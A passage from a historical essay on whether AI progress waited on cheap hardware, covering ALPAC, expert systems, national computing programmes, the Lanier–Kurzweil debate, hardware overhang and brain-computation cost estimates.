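A few applications kept access to the largest computers throughout. IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel all sponsored chess programs at some point, because a winning machine brought its maker millions of dollars' worth of free advertising. Moravec's other two exceptions were oil exploration, where a good result was worth a great deal of money, and intelligence gathering, where it mattered to national security. He said that much of this work was secret and gave no figures, so the oil example rests on his word. Roland and Shiman provide a little more evidence on intelligence gathering. They describe DARPA projects from around 1990 to analyse intercepted speech, documents and images for the intelligence agencies, though this does not establish what computers those agencies used in the 1970s.

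These cases show that the plateau was partly a choice, since sponsors provided much bigger machines when they expected something in return. That gives some support to the first half of the incentive premise, that a large enough reward attracts the spending. But each of these rewards was for a narrow result, and none of the chess sponsors was trying to save on wages. The quickest way to win at chess was to build chips that could do nothing else. Moravec estimated Deep Blue's power for any other purpose at only about a thousand MIPS.

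### Translation, where the funders also paid the wages

Early machine translation comes closer to a test of the whole incentive premise, because the US government was both paying for the research and employing the translators it might replace. The Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency wanted to read Russian documents, and for about a decade they funded work on translating them automatically. They then asked a committee known as ALPAC for advice. In *Language and Machines* (1966), ALPAC took the motive for most of this funding to be clearly practical, and judged the work on that basis.

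The committee put the cost at $20 million over ten years. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks American research on translation got $12 million to $13 million. The $20 million also included conferences, work abroad and the committee's own expenses. Perhaps two-thirds of the air force's grants went on computer equipment.

Human translators were cheap and plentiful. Federal translators earned about $6,850 a year, compared with a median of $9,000 for government scientists. About 500 translators in Washington were registered as wanting work, but the employment service had no requests for a full-time one. An air force centre took 109 days to deliver a machine-translated document, mostly because people had to edit and produce the final text, while its outside contract translators took at least 65. Readers could have the raw output instead, but it took them about twice as long to read. The committee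 calculated that this made human translation cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers.

The committee concluded that "there is no emergency in the field of translation." According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years, although a few projects lasted into the 1970s.

This was a break-even calculation, and once the funders saw the result, they acted much as the incentive premise implies they would, since they had little to gain from replacing cheap workers with something slower and worse. But by then they had already paid for ten years of research without waiting for the hardware to become cheap, so the episode does not support the idea that nobody had a reason to try.

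Better computers would have helped, but probably not enough. In *Reflections on the History and Present State of Machine Translation* (1995), Hutchins writes that the first researchers had too little computer memory and slow storage, and "even more crucially" could expect no help from linguists, who had neglected syntax and almost ignored meaning. On the other hand, small machines could also mislead the people using them. The committee's chairman, John Pierce, warned that small experiments with miniature models of language had been "seriously deceptive". A 1954 demonstration had produced more readable English than the general-purpose systems of ten years later, because its builders designed it for a restricted set of sentences.

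### Speech and expert systems

Speech recognition provides the strongest evidence that inadequate hardware held AI back. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years, starting in 1971, to developing programs that could understand continuous speech. Most researchers tried to give the computer rules of English and facts about the speaker. James and Janet Baker, then graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, relied instead on the probability that particular words would follow one another, and their program soon outperformed its competitors.

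After finishing their doctorates in 1975, James and Janet Baker moved to IBM, where they built a speech recognition system with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. It took about an hour to decode a single sentence on one of the company's System/370 computers. In 1993 they realised that desktop computers would soon be fast enough for continuous dictation, and in 1997 their company, Dragon Systems, began selling a program that did this with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. They had waited roughly twenty years for an affordable computer that was fast enough. Some of the wait was also for better software, since DARPA spent much of that time funding improved methods and yearly tests, but no version of the program could have been sold if it took an hour per sentence.

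Expert systems, which apply rules collected by interviewing specialists, could be useful on very modest machines. Work on DENDRAL, which identified molecules from laboratory measurements, began on a computer that managed at most 100,000 arithmetic operations per second. By the mid-1980s the computer maker Digital Equipment estimated that XCON, which worked out how to configure its products for each customer, was saving it $40 million a year. Bostrom's view that AI would pay at every step along the way looks right here, since XCON was saving money decades before anyone expected brain-scale hardware to become cheap.

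The difficulty was putting knowledge into expert systems and keeping it current. The medical program MYCIN took 20 person-years to produce 475 rules. The National Research Council notes that some companies found their systems "brittle" because a small change in knowledge or practice could make them obsolete. A faster computer would apply the same rules sooner, but people would still have to write them.

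The history of expert systems also independently supports Solomonoff's complaint that commercial success was drawing students away from general theory. Roland and Shiman report that companies tempted students out of graduate school with salaries of $30,000. They also report that Edward Feigenbaum, who led the work on DENDRAL, set up a master's degree at Stanford to teach students enough AI to build practical applications, but not enough to become career researchers.

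Public money was also moving away from basic research, which fell from about 60% of the budget of DARPA's computing office at the start of the 1970s to 42% in the 1980 financial year. Congress had briefly barred the Defense Department from research without a direct military use, and George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, kept demanding practical results after the law had changed.

This strengthens the objection to the incentive premise in Solomonoff's account, because in the 1980s the prospect of profit led people to work on whatever they could sell that year.

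### Two national programmes

Japan's Fifth Generation project ran from 1982 to 1992. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts its cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and its staff at around 100 young engineers. They built parallel computers, with about 1,000 processors in total, to draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge. *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, by ICOT, the institute that ran the project, says the machines had the most powerful symbol-processing capability in the world and lists applications such as legal reasoning and theorem proving.

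Accounts differ on whether the project aimed at general intelligence. Roland and Shiman describe its goal as machines "capable of human intelligence". But Shapiro (1992), reporting on the project as it ended, cited his own summary from ten years earlier, which described the goal as building systems for the major computer applications of the next decade. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, thought the public had mistaken a broader vision for the project's final targets.

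Bibel put the Fifth Generation's economic impact so far at "probably close to zero", though he thought this an unfair way to judge basic research and was impressed by the technical results. Shapiro compared the evaluation workshop to psychological warfare, with one supporter of logic programming after another urging officials to extend the project, so some of the praise should be discounted. On balance, the Fifth Generation looks more like an ambitious computing project than a failed attempt at human-level AI.

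The American programme, Strategic Computing, had a grander aim. DARPA spent just over $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993, hoping to combine better chips, parallel computers and AI software into "machine intelligence". It planned to raise annual funding for the AI part from $14 million to $44 million, and one observer worried that there would be too few scientists to use the money. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, wanted general-purpose tools. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, believed that Congress would pay only for specific products, so DARPA also promised a self-driving army vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for planning naval battles.

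The hardware beat the plan's target of a billion arithmetic operations per second by 1992, with an Intel machine reaching 8.6 billion in 1991. The software results were mixed. Speech and language programs met or exceeded their goals, and the navy got useful planning systems. But DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant, and its contractors never produced the general-purpose expert system that was supposed to serve all three applications. Roland and Shiman conclude that AI had "proved unable to exploit the powerful machines" that the same programme had built. DARPA turned to problems such as weather prediction, the kind of work Moravec expected supercomputer owners to prefer.

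This is the closest the period came to an experiment on the hardware argument, since one agency bought much faster computers and paid people to write intelligent software for them. Intelligent software did not follow within the decade. However, 8.6 billion operations per second is only about 1/3,500 of Moravec's estimate for the brain, after conversion to FLOP/s. The computers were also hard to program, and one head of the computing office cut the AI funding partway through. The result therefore counts against the idea that every increase in computing power brings a matching increase in intelligence, but it is little evidence of what would happen at brain scale. In *ARPA and SCI*, Gwern similarly suggests that it was too early for many of the programme's goals.

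### How much of the effort was aimed at general intelligence

The founders of AI wanted general intelligence and didn't wait for brain-scale hardware before trying to build it. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth meeting rested on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. In the same year, Herbert Simon predicted machines with the full range of human thought "in a visible future". He and Allen Newell soon wrote a program called the General Problem Solver.

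Early AI researchers had very little money at first. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the Dartmouth meeting. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started their project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. IBM had helped to launch the field and had plenty of computers, but around 1960 an internal report argued strongly against broad support for AI. Funding improved in the 1960s, when DARPA, then called ARPA, began supporting the main centres. At MIT, about a third of a $2.3 million annual budget went to AI, with few specific objectives.

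A few people were still working on general AI in the 1980s. Solomonoff considered Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko promising work towards a general theory. It had succeeded in several fields, but Lenat could not get it to devise good rules of thumb for itself.

The US government spent about $1.05 billion on AI research from 1984 to 1988, including Strategic Computing, according to the National Research Council. Only about a third of this was for basic research. The total is around $3 billion in 2024 prices. By the estimate given earlier, OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. If that counts as a year of full-scale effort, five boom years of US government funding amount to less than one such year, and the claim that effort was low looks fairly strong.

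Money is a poor measure of some kinds of effort, though, because spotting an easy idea does not take $5 billion. If human-level AI had needed only a simple insight that would run on a small computer, several decades of attention from people as able as Newell, Simon, McCarthy and Minsky should have had a good chance of finding it. Their failure is decent evidence against McCarthy's view that the computers of 1976 would have been enough with the right program. It is much weaker evidence about methods that only work on large machines, because hardly anyone could try those.

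Lack of hardware probably explains most of the delay in products like dictation software, where a workable method existed but was too slow. It explains part of the trouble with translation and little of the trouble with expert systems, at least directly. The indirect effect may be larger. Learning from data became worthwhile only on larger machines, as with Moravec's text-reading programs, so small computers may have kept researchers writing rules long after they should have stopped. The Bakers' experience fits this, but they had found the better method by 1975, on the computers of the time, while most of their colleagues were still working on something else.

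## The objection that software does not follow hardware, 2000 to 2012

By 2000 the plateau in AI's computing power was over, and a typical program had about a thousand times as much computing power as ten years earlier. Critics of the hardware argument could now see what the extra speed had done for software, and some were unimpressed. At a Stanford symposium that spring, the computer scientist Bill Joy brought up Moore's law, the trend by which the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. He joked that the size of operating systems seemed to follow the law while their function stayed fixed. Broderick (2000), in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, quotes the joke from a *Wired* report and wonders why the audience howled.

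### Lanier's laptop

Jaron Lanier, also a computer scientist, turned this complaint into an argument in *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay published on the website Edge in September 2000. He attacked several beliefs he thought common among technologists, including that Moore's law would inevitably improve the quality of information systems as well as their quantity. Moravec and Kurzweil were among his targets.

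He thought software showed "a reverse Moore's Law". As processors got faster and memory got cheaper, programs became slower and more bloated and used up the gains. He admitted that this was not entirely fair, since speech recognition and translation had improved and people were learning to run larger databases and networks.

His main example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search their contents. Around 1990 the indexing took about an hour. Ten years later his laptop was far faster and had far more capacity, but the indexing had to run overnight.

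Lanier gave several reasons for this. Doubling the size of a problem usually more than doubles the work. Parts of a computer also improve at different rates, and in his laptop the disk had grown faster than the connection to it. Large programs accumulate old code, which causes many small incompatibilities. He called the underlying problem "brittleness", meaning that software "breaks before it bends". He also blamed commercial pressure. Because processors improve quickly, companies rush to release revisions, and hurried programmers leave problems for their successors. This resembles Solomonoff's complaint about expert systems.

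How much a faster computer helps depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. If a computer becomes 1,000 times faster and the work grows in proportion to the size, it can handle a problem 1,000 times as large in the same time. If the work grows with the square of the size, it can handle one about 32 times as large. If the work doubles with every item added, as it does in some searches through combinations, it can handle only about ten more items.

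The hardware argument has a fixed target, which makes this difficulty less serious than it would be if human-level AI were a problem that kept growing. A bookkeeper's job does not become a thousand times larger when computers become a thousand times faster, and a brain already does the job with a limited number of operations. Steeply rising computing requirements could still matter in the search for the right program, because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. Lanier's laptop is weak evidence about that search, and it was also doing a bigger job than its predecessor. If its disk held 100 times as many files and the indexing took ten times as long, it was indexing ten times as many files an hour.

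Lanier saw "no evidence that Moore's Law is steep enough" to overcome these problems without new, unforeseeable intellectual achievements. He asked whether software is unwieldy only because of human error or because of something intrinsic to software. He called this the most important question about the future if Moravec and Kurzweil were at all credible. He leaned towards an intrinsic cause but claimed only "metaphorical support" for it. In every system he knew of, a layer that can change quickly cannot change very much. Germs, for example, soon evolve resistance to a drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. By analogy, he doubted that a neural network running on an ordinary operating system would grow until it had an insight and rewrote the system beneath it.

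Human learning fits this analogy poorly. People can learn a new trade in a few years with no change to their genes, and an artificial worker would need to do little more than that. The slow layer, in this case the genes, matters only if it has to change before the fast layer can learn enough.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil answered in *One Half an Argument*, also on Edge. He pointed out that in 1985, a $5,000 speech recognition program had a 1,000-word vocabulary and relatively poor accuracy, needed three hours of training, and could not handle continuous speech. By the time he wrote, a $50 program had a 100,000-word vocabulary and could handle continuous speech after five minutes of training.

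This is a good answer to the claim that software gets worse. But speech recognition is a favourable case, because the Bakers already had a workable method in 1975. It shows that cheap hardware leads to software that people already roughly know how to write, which doesn't address Lanier's doubt about software that nobody knows how to write.

Kurzweil also estimated that the productivity of software developers doubled about every six years, while the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every year. He based the first figure on his own experience that three or four people could do in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people at least a year 25 years earlier. At these rates, after thirty years computing would be about a billion times cheaper and programmers 32 times as productive. So even on Kurzweil's figures, programmers' productivity would fall further behind hardware,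 and he agreed that enough hardware was "necessary but not sufficient".

Kurzweil expected the missing methods to come from the brain. His best example was Lloyd Watts, who had built software models of more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing. The models could pick out one speaker against background noise when used as the first stage of a speech recognition system, which earlier systems could not. Kurzweil thought it conservative to expect detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years, by about 2030.

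Bostrom had also relied on neuroscience, but he hoped that the brain used only two or three learning rules. Kurzweil stressed that the brain "is not one big neural net" and that each region has its own organisation, which means copying it would take much longer. Success with a dozen regions is weak evidence for a date when all of them will be finished. Kurzweil's timetable depended on brain scanning and neuroscience, so it gave no particular role to wages or the price at which a machine undercuts a worker.

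Kurzweil's answer to brittleness has held up better. He worked on pattern recognition, which usually relied on methods he called self-organising, such as neural networks, which adjust themselves to examples, and genetic algorithms, which vary candidate solutions and keep the best. Such programs can behave in complex ways that their designers did not program and cannot predict. Lanier's account of old code and hurried programmers applies mostly to software that people write line by line. If a program learns most of its behaviour, the code that people write can stay fairly small. Kurzweil warned that these methods were no easy short cut, but the AI systems of the 2020s are based far more on them than on models of brain regions.

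### Never, or only later

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organised the Stanford symposium. According to Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, the speakers disagreed mainly about how soon intelligent machines would arrive and how dangerous self-replicating machines would be. None thought that intelligent machines were impossible or that Moore's law would run out. Hofstadter admitted that this was partly because the panel included no serious naysayers.

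In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher of mind David Chalmers considers whether machines will match human intelligence and then rapidly exceed it. He discusses J. R. Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose, who had all argued that no computer program could reproduce human thought, and who might therefore count as denying that software follows hardware. Chalmers replied that AI need not be a conventional program. If Penrose is right that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can capture, engineers could in principle build a machine that uses the same processes.

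That reply leaves AI possible but does not save the hardware argument. Moravec extended the price trend for ordinary computers, and if Penrose is right, they could never run a human-level program at any price. Dreyfus's objection does less damage to the argument. He rejected the idea that the brain follows symbolic rules, but he allowed that it might work in some other mechanical way, perhaps as a network of simple connected units, which ordinary computers can simulate. John Searle and Ned Block argued that a machine could behave exactly like a person and still have no mind, but an employer paying for the work would have the same reason to use the machine either way.

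Most of the period's critics denied only that the software would come soon. Chalmers cites Hofstadter as doubting both the use of hardware trends and, more generally, any forecast measured in decades. The blog post *Is the singularity near?* (2006) describes Hofstadter's best point at that year's Singularity Summit as the need for much more rigorous discussion of the subject. By 2023 he had changed his mind. In an interview quoted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said that progress had "completely caught me off guard", and that part of him now expected AI to overtake people in 5 years and part of him in 20. His reversal is a reason to distrust his earlier confidence about timing, but it is weaker evidence about hardware, because progress could have surprised him for reasons other than hardware.

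Chalmers thought the history of AI suggested that "the biggest bottleneck on the path to AI is software, not hardware". Researchers had to find the right algorithms, and he believed nobody had come close. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, or by about 2040, though he gave it a better than even chance before 2100. He defined it as AI at least as intelligent as an average human, a definition that does not directly cover jobs. He noted that some early forecasts depended on hardware trends. In 1996 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had used them to predict that a singularity, or runaway growth in machine intelligence, would arrive by 2021, but he later abandoned both the date and the argument.

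The history of AI is weaker evidence for this objection than Chalmers suggests. Researchers had mostly worked on computers far smaller than the best supercomputers, so by 2010 they had learned little about which algorithms would succeed at brain scale. Moravec had hoped in 1976 that a design would be ready and waiting for a bigger computer, but researchers did know that nobody had a convincing one.

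Chalmers also assumed that people who can do something will do it if they are motivated enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable. Like Bostrom's economic payoffs, this assumption explains why people would build human-level AI once they knew how, but not how they would learn to build it.

McCarthy had taken the software view further than any of these critics. Moravec recalled McCarthy's joke that AI needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". If that were true, the price of computing could not be used to predict when AI would arrive.

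### Where faster computers had helped

Shulman and Sandberg presented their paper at a philosophy conference in Munich in October 2010. They asked how much hardware improvements had advanced AI, and what would follow if software turned out to be the limit. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg reported that the link between better hardware and better AI was "pretty weak, but not non-existent" in many fields. He credited faster computers with some amazing improvements in chess, text processing and computer vision. They had also let researchers use larger datasets and evolve new algorithms automatically. The growth of the computer industry also helped indirectly by drawing more clever people into computer science. But software improvements often seemed to produce bigger jumps in performance.

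These examples involve several mechanisms. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) distinguishes the direct effect of faster hardware, which makes the same algorithm perform better, from the indirect effect, which lets researchers run more experiments and so find better algorithms. New software can also make a large machine useful by spreading work across many processors. Chess programs gained a great deal from the direct effect. Automatic evolution of algorithms is closer to what the software premise requires, because the computer generates some of the new algorithms.

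Separating hardware's contribution from software's is difficult even in chess. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, the later program Stockfish can match Deep Blue on an ordinary desktop processor from 1994. The hardware of 1994 was therefore good enough, but the program did not yet exist. Stockfish's programmers developed and tested it on much faster computers, however, so better hardware may have contributed to the program itself. Later researchers tried to measure how much software progress depends on having more computing power for development and testing.

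Sandberg's broadest evidence was that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. The comparison is suggestive, but AI programs did not get the whole billionfold increase. By Moravec's figures, they got almost none of it before 1990. Even if the computing power available to them had kept doubling every year after 2000, it would have reached only a hundredth of his estimate for the brain by 2010. There is also no scale for measuring whether machine intelligence has grown less than a billionfold, and most of the extra computer scientists were presumably not working on AI.

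### The serial bottleneck

Shulman and Sandberg suspected that AI was being held back by a serial bottleneck, a chain of discoveries that must come one after another, so that more people or money hardly shortens it. Sandberg expected one because the necessary inventions are very rare, some of the insight and work they require cannot be divided among more researchers, and experiments take time to design and run before their results can guide the next step. He thought that 10,000 people working for one year "likely cannot beat" 1,000 people working for ten, although both add up to 10,000 person-years.

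A simple model with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose human-level AI needs ten discoveries in sequence. Each requires 500 researcher-years of work that people can divide among themselves, and then half a year of experiments that nobody can speed up. With *R* researchers, the total time in years is

*T = 10 × (0.5 + 500 ÷ R)*

A thousand researchers need ten years. Ten thousand need 5.5 years, so after one year they have made only one discovery and are partway through the second. A million researchers still need slightly more than five years.

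This is a possible answer to Hanson's suggestion about waiting for cheap hardware and then hiring millions of researchers. It also limits how much the economic incentive can speed up the work. A larger financial reward can fund more researchers, but once there are enough of them, most of the remaining time is spent waiting. If the chain is long, investors could respond exactly as the incentive premise predicts and still wait decades.

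Faster hardware could shorten some of that waiting. If computation takes up half of each six-month experiment, a machine ten times faster cuts the experiment to about 3.3 months, and a thousand researchers finish in about 7.8 years. Faster computers ease a serial bottleneck when researchers are waiting for programs to finish, but they may not help when researchers are waiting for new ideas.

The bottleneck also makes low effort a weaker explanation for AI's past failures. If a large field advances only a little faster than a modest one, the modest efforts of earlier decades should have covered a good part of the chain, and continued failure suggests that the chain is long. The explanation still holds if early AI was so small that the main problem was having too few people to share the work. In the model above, 100 researchers would need 55 years.

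Sandberg's direct evidence for a serial bottleneck was that inventions did not seem to arrive much faster than in the past, even though the field had grown. The same pattern would appear if the easy ideas had come first, or if most newcomers worked on products. Extra money for basic research would do more good if newcomers were working on products than if the bottleneck were serial. The record up to 2010 therefore gives some reason to expect a lag longer than the two decades in Shulman and Sandberg's software premise, but it does not show how far extra money would shorten that lag.

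### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

Shulman and Sandberg then asked what the arrival of human-level AI would be like on each view. Their reasoning uses two dates. *H* is the first year a leading project can afford enough hardware to run one human-level AI, and *S* is the year the software is ready. The AI arrives in the later of the two years.

1. **If the software is ready by *H*,** the project has to wait for hardware. When the AI arrives, it uses nearly all the computing power its makers can afford. Sandberg imagined it running on some future equivalent of Google's servers or of the supercomputer Sequoia. There is little left over for more copies, so their number grows only as fast as hardware improves.
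2. **If the software comes after *H*,** hardware goes on getting cheaper while the project waits. If the amount of computing a fixed budget can buy doubles every *d* years, the project can run about *2^((S − H)/d)* copies as soon as the software works. It could instead run fewer copies that are faster or larger.

For example, suppose the machine for one artificial worker costs $100 million in year *H*, runs around the clock for three years, and uses negligible electricity. The worker then costs about $3,800 an hour. If the software is available in year *H* and hardware prices halve every 18 months, the hourly cost takes almost eleven years to fall to $25, and employers can adopt the system gradually, starting with very valuable work. But if the software arrives 15 years after *H*, $100 million buys enough hardware to run about a thousand copies at less than $4 an hour each, and ordinary employers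 could want them immediately.

Sandberg concluded that people who are optimistic about software should expect an early intelligence explosion that at first grows only as fast as Moore's law, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. He thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth arrival.

The second case is a hardware overhang, which AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software is developed, and the owners can divert it to that purpose. Without an overhang, the first systems are expensive and therefore remain rare. Writing for the Singularity Institute, Anna Salamon (2011) reported that most AI researchers suspected software was the bottleneck, and argued that if they were right, extra hardware might let the first human-level systems think far faster than people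 do. Extra chips are easier to use for running more copies than for speeding up one mind, which requires faster chips or work that can be split among them.

The term later took on other meanings. *Measuring hardware overhang* uses it for how much more performance new chess algorithms can get out of old machines. Other writers use it to mean that developers could quickly make their largest training runs much bigger, or that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists, which is roughly hardware sufficiency.

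Sandberg found the late case worrying because people would have little warning. After decades of disappointing progress, one insight could lead almost immediately to many capable machines, and few institutions would have prepared for something that seemed unlikely. He considered slowing Moore's law but doubted that anyone would want to. He also suggested speeding up research on brain emulation, which copies a particular brain in software and might arrive while hardware was still the limit. But if neuroscience lagged behind hardware, emulation would face the same overhang.

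A large overhang is also hard to reconcile with the incentive premise. Every year the software is late, hardware gets cheaper and the profit from supplying the missing program grows. If profit reliably produced software, somebody would close the gap before it became very wide. A gap of several decades would mean either that investors had ignored a growing opportunity for profit or that their money could not buy the discoveries, as the serial bottleneck implies.

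The claim that an early arrival would be gradual has held up less well, because it assumes that a project with just enough hardware to create the AI has just enough to run it. Training can require much more hardware than running the finished system. Suppose training takes 10²⁴ FLOP, the lifetime figure given earlier. To finish in about 100 days, a laboratory needs roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If the finished system runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the same computers can run 100 copies the day after training ends. If training takes a thousand times as much computation over the same period, the laboratory needs enough hardware to run 100,000 copies. Training that requires this much computation therefore creates an overhang even if nobody had to wait for the software.

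AI systems could also improve their own software without more hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the first systems able to fully automate AI research might produce dramatically better ones within months using the same computers. It acknowledges that limited computing power would restrict their experiments and that training each new generation could take months, but argues that both obstacles could be worked around.

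*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives conditions for an explosion on fixed hardware. They depend largely on σ, which measures how easily research labour can substitute for computing power. If σ is above 1, the two are good substitutes, and an explosion requires φ + λ > 1, where φ measures how strongly past discoveries speed up new ones and λ measures how much extra research effort helps. If σ is below 1, additional AI researchers soon run short of computers to experiment on. An explosion then requires φ > 1, and in that case a constant number of human researchers could set one off by themselves. Sandberg's gradual early case is therefore much safer if σ is below 1.

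The time needed to build power supplies, cooling and data centres could also slow the spread of a system after its software is ready. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a developer can deploy a system only if the available infrastructure can supply the computing it requires. This constraint supports the gradual case, though algorithmic progress weakens it by reducing the computing each system requires.

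AI could also arrive late but smoothly. By using two dates, Shulman and Sandberg treat the software as either missing or finished. If it improves a piece at a time, programs can take over some tasks years before they can do nearly all of them, and employers will already be buying computers to run those programs. When the last missing ability arrived, the industry would already be large and much of the hardware would be in use.

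## When a brain's worth of computing became cheaper than a worker, 2008 to 2026

To judge whether the software for human-level AI is late, we need to know when brain-scale hardware became affordable. That requires a price for computing, a wage to compare it with, and an estimate of how much computing a brain does. Most of the uncertainty comes from the brain estimate. Estimates since 2008 range from 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, which would cost between three cents and $30 billion an hour at late-2026 prices.

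### What the estimates count

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom worked out how much computing it would take to emulate a brain, and found that it depends on how much biological detail the copy needs. Grace later used the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop considered most plausible:

- **Spiking neural network, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.** The program tracks when each neuron fires and how its connections pass the signal on.
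- **Electrophysiology, 10²² FLOP/s.** The program divides the neurons into about 10¹⁵ small compartments and updates the electrical state of each one 10,000 times a second, at about a thousand operations per update.
- **Metabolome, 10²⁵ FLOP/s.** The program uses ten times as many compartments and follows about a hundred chemicals in each.

These are the costs of copying a brain, but an employer only wants the brain's work done. The costs matter to the hardware argument only if engineers can't find a cheaper way to do that work.

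In 2009, J. Storrs Hall estimated the cost of brain-scale hardware in *Early retirement*, published by the Foresight Institute. He took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second as a reasonable upper bound for doing a brain's worth of work. For the lower bound he guessed a tenth of that, partly because the retina is probably unusually efficient and much of the brain is wiring. Graphics processors, which perform many simple calculations at once, then cost about $2,500 per trillion operations per second, including the rest of the computer. The hardware for a brain's worth of work therefore cost between $25,000 and $250,000. Spread over three years of continuous use, that is about $1 to $10 an hour, so on Hall's figures the hardware was already cheaper than most workers.

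AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* counts the signals that pass between neurons, which are easier to estimate than operations. TEPS, or traversed edges per second, measures how fast a supercomputer can follow the links in a large network. The brain has about 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, and each passes on between 0.1 and 2 signals a second, which gives 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. Sequoia, the fastest machine in the November 2014 rankings, reached 0.23 × 10¹⁴, just above the low end of that range. At the prices of the time, a brain's worth of communication cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour.

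This method assumes that following one link in the benchmark is equivalent to one signal crossing a synapse, and that communication inside neurons can be ignored. It also treats the brain's network and the benchmark's as comparable, although a neuron has thousands of connections and a point in the benchmark's network has about 32. The estimate is still useful because its errors are largely independent of those in the other methods.

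Carlsmith compared several methods in 2020. As he explains in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), he gave most weight to adding up the work that neurons do:

1. Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each one on the receiving neuron.
2. Each of the 10¹¹ neurons also has to "decide" whether to fire. He allowed 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for that.
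3. Each of these budgets comes to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought learning would probably fit within the same range, though he was unsure, and that slower chemical signals would add little.

Carlsmith also updated Moravec's calculation from the retina. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. Artificial neural networks that predict how its cells fire need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, compared with Moravec's 10⁹. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith treated the result as only weak evidence that his main range was too low, because such networks may use far more computation than the task requires.

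Carlsmith based an upper bound on the computing needed to match the brain on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough for at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If each FLOP involves at least one erasure, the brain cannot perform more than that many FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not think the argument was conclusive, but it helps explain why he gave less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

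He estimated how much computing would be enough, whereas forecasters usually ask how much is necessary. A cleverer design might need much less than his figures. He also warned that it is easier to show that some amount is enough than to show that it is necessary.

### Grace's prices

In April 2015 Grace found that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s cost about $100 an hour. At that price, Moravec's estimate for the brain, converted to 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, came to about $3 an hour, and Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s came to $1,000 an hour. Computing for the three levels of brain emulation would have cost $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion an hour.

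She said that if Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was right and hardware mattered much more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution". She estimated that this much computing became cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009.

Moravec's chart did not reach the human brain until around 2020, although his prices were close to hers. His trend implied about $1 for a billion FLOP/s in 2015, and she had found about $3. Their dates differed because his price threshold for brain-scale hardware was $1,000 and hers was $1 million. Her threshold assumed a computer that works around the clock for three years and replaces someone paid $50 an hour. If it works only 40 hours a week, it replaces about 6,200 hours of labour and is worth about $310,000. Using that threshold still moves Moravec's date ten years earlier.

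Grace's arithmetic is right. Moravec's $1,000 makes more sense as what a household might pay for a robot's brain than as the price at which an employer would break even.

Her price for computing is less certain. AI Impacts' *2015 FLOPS prices* (2018) reports that other records put the price of a billion FLOP/s below $1 from 2008 onwards, and that AI Impacts could not explain the discrepancy. If those records are right, all her hourly costs should be at least three times lower. This would make little difference, because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of thousands.

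The rate at which prices fall matters more, because Grace used it to forecast when hardware matching the larger estimates would become affordable. She expected the hardware for Kurzweil's estimate of the brain to reach $100 an hour in about 2019, and the hardware for the three emulation estimates to reach that price in 2027, 2043 and 2055. Moravec had already become more cautious by 2009, when he wrote that cost reductions had slowed since 1990 and allowed another 20 or 30 years to close the gap. Grace knew of no evidence for a slowdown, but AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* later found that the price of computing on the cheapest hardware was falling tenfold only every 10 to 16 years. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* reported that the lowest launch price per FLOP/s had not fallen since 2017, although it had also stopped falling for a time between 2009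 and 2011.

### A 30% chance that it had already happened

AI Impacts then turned the comparison into a formula. In a 2017 estimate that it last updated in 2020, AI Impacts gave the waiting time in years as

*T = log_R (H ÷ C)*

where *H* is the computing power per dollar at which a machine costs no more than a person, *C* is what a dollar buys now, and *R* is the factor by which that improves each year.

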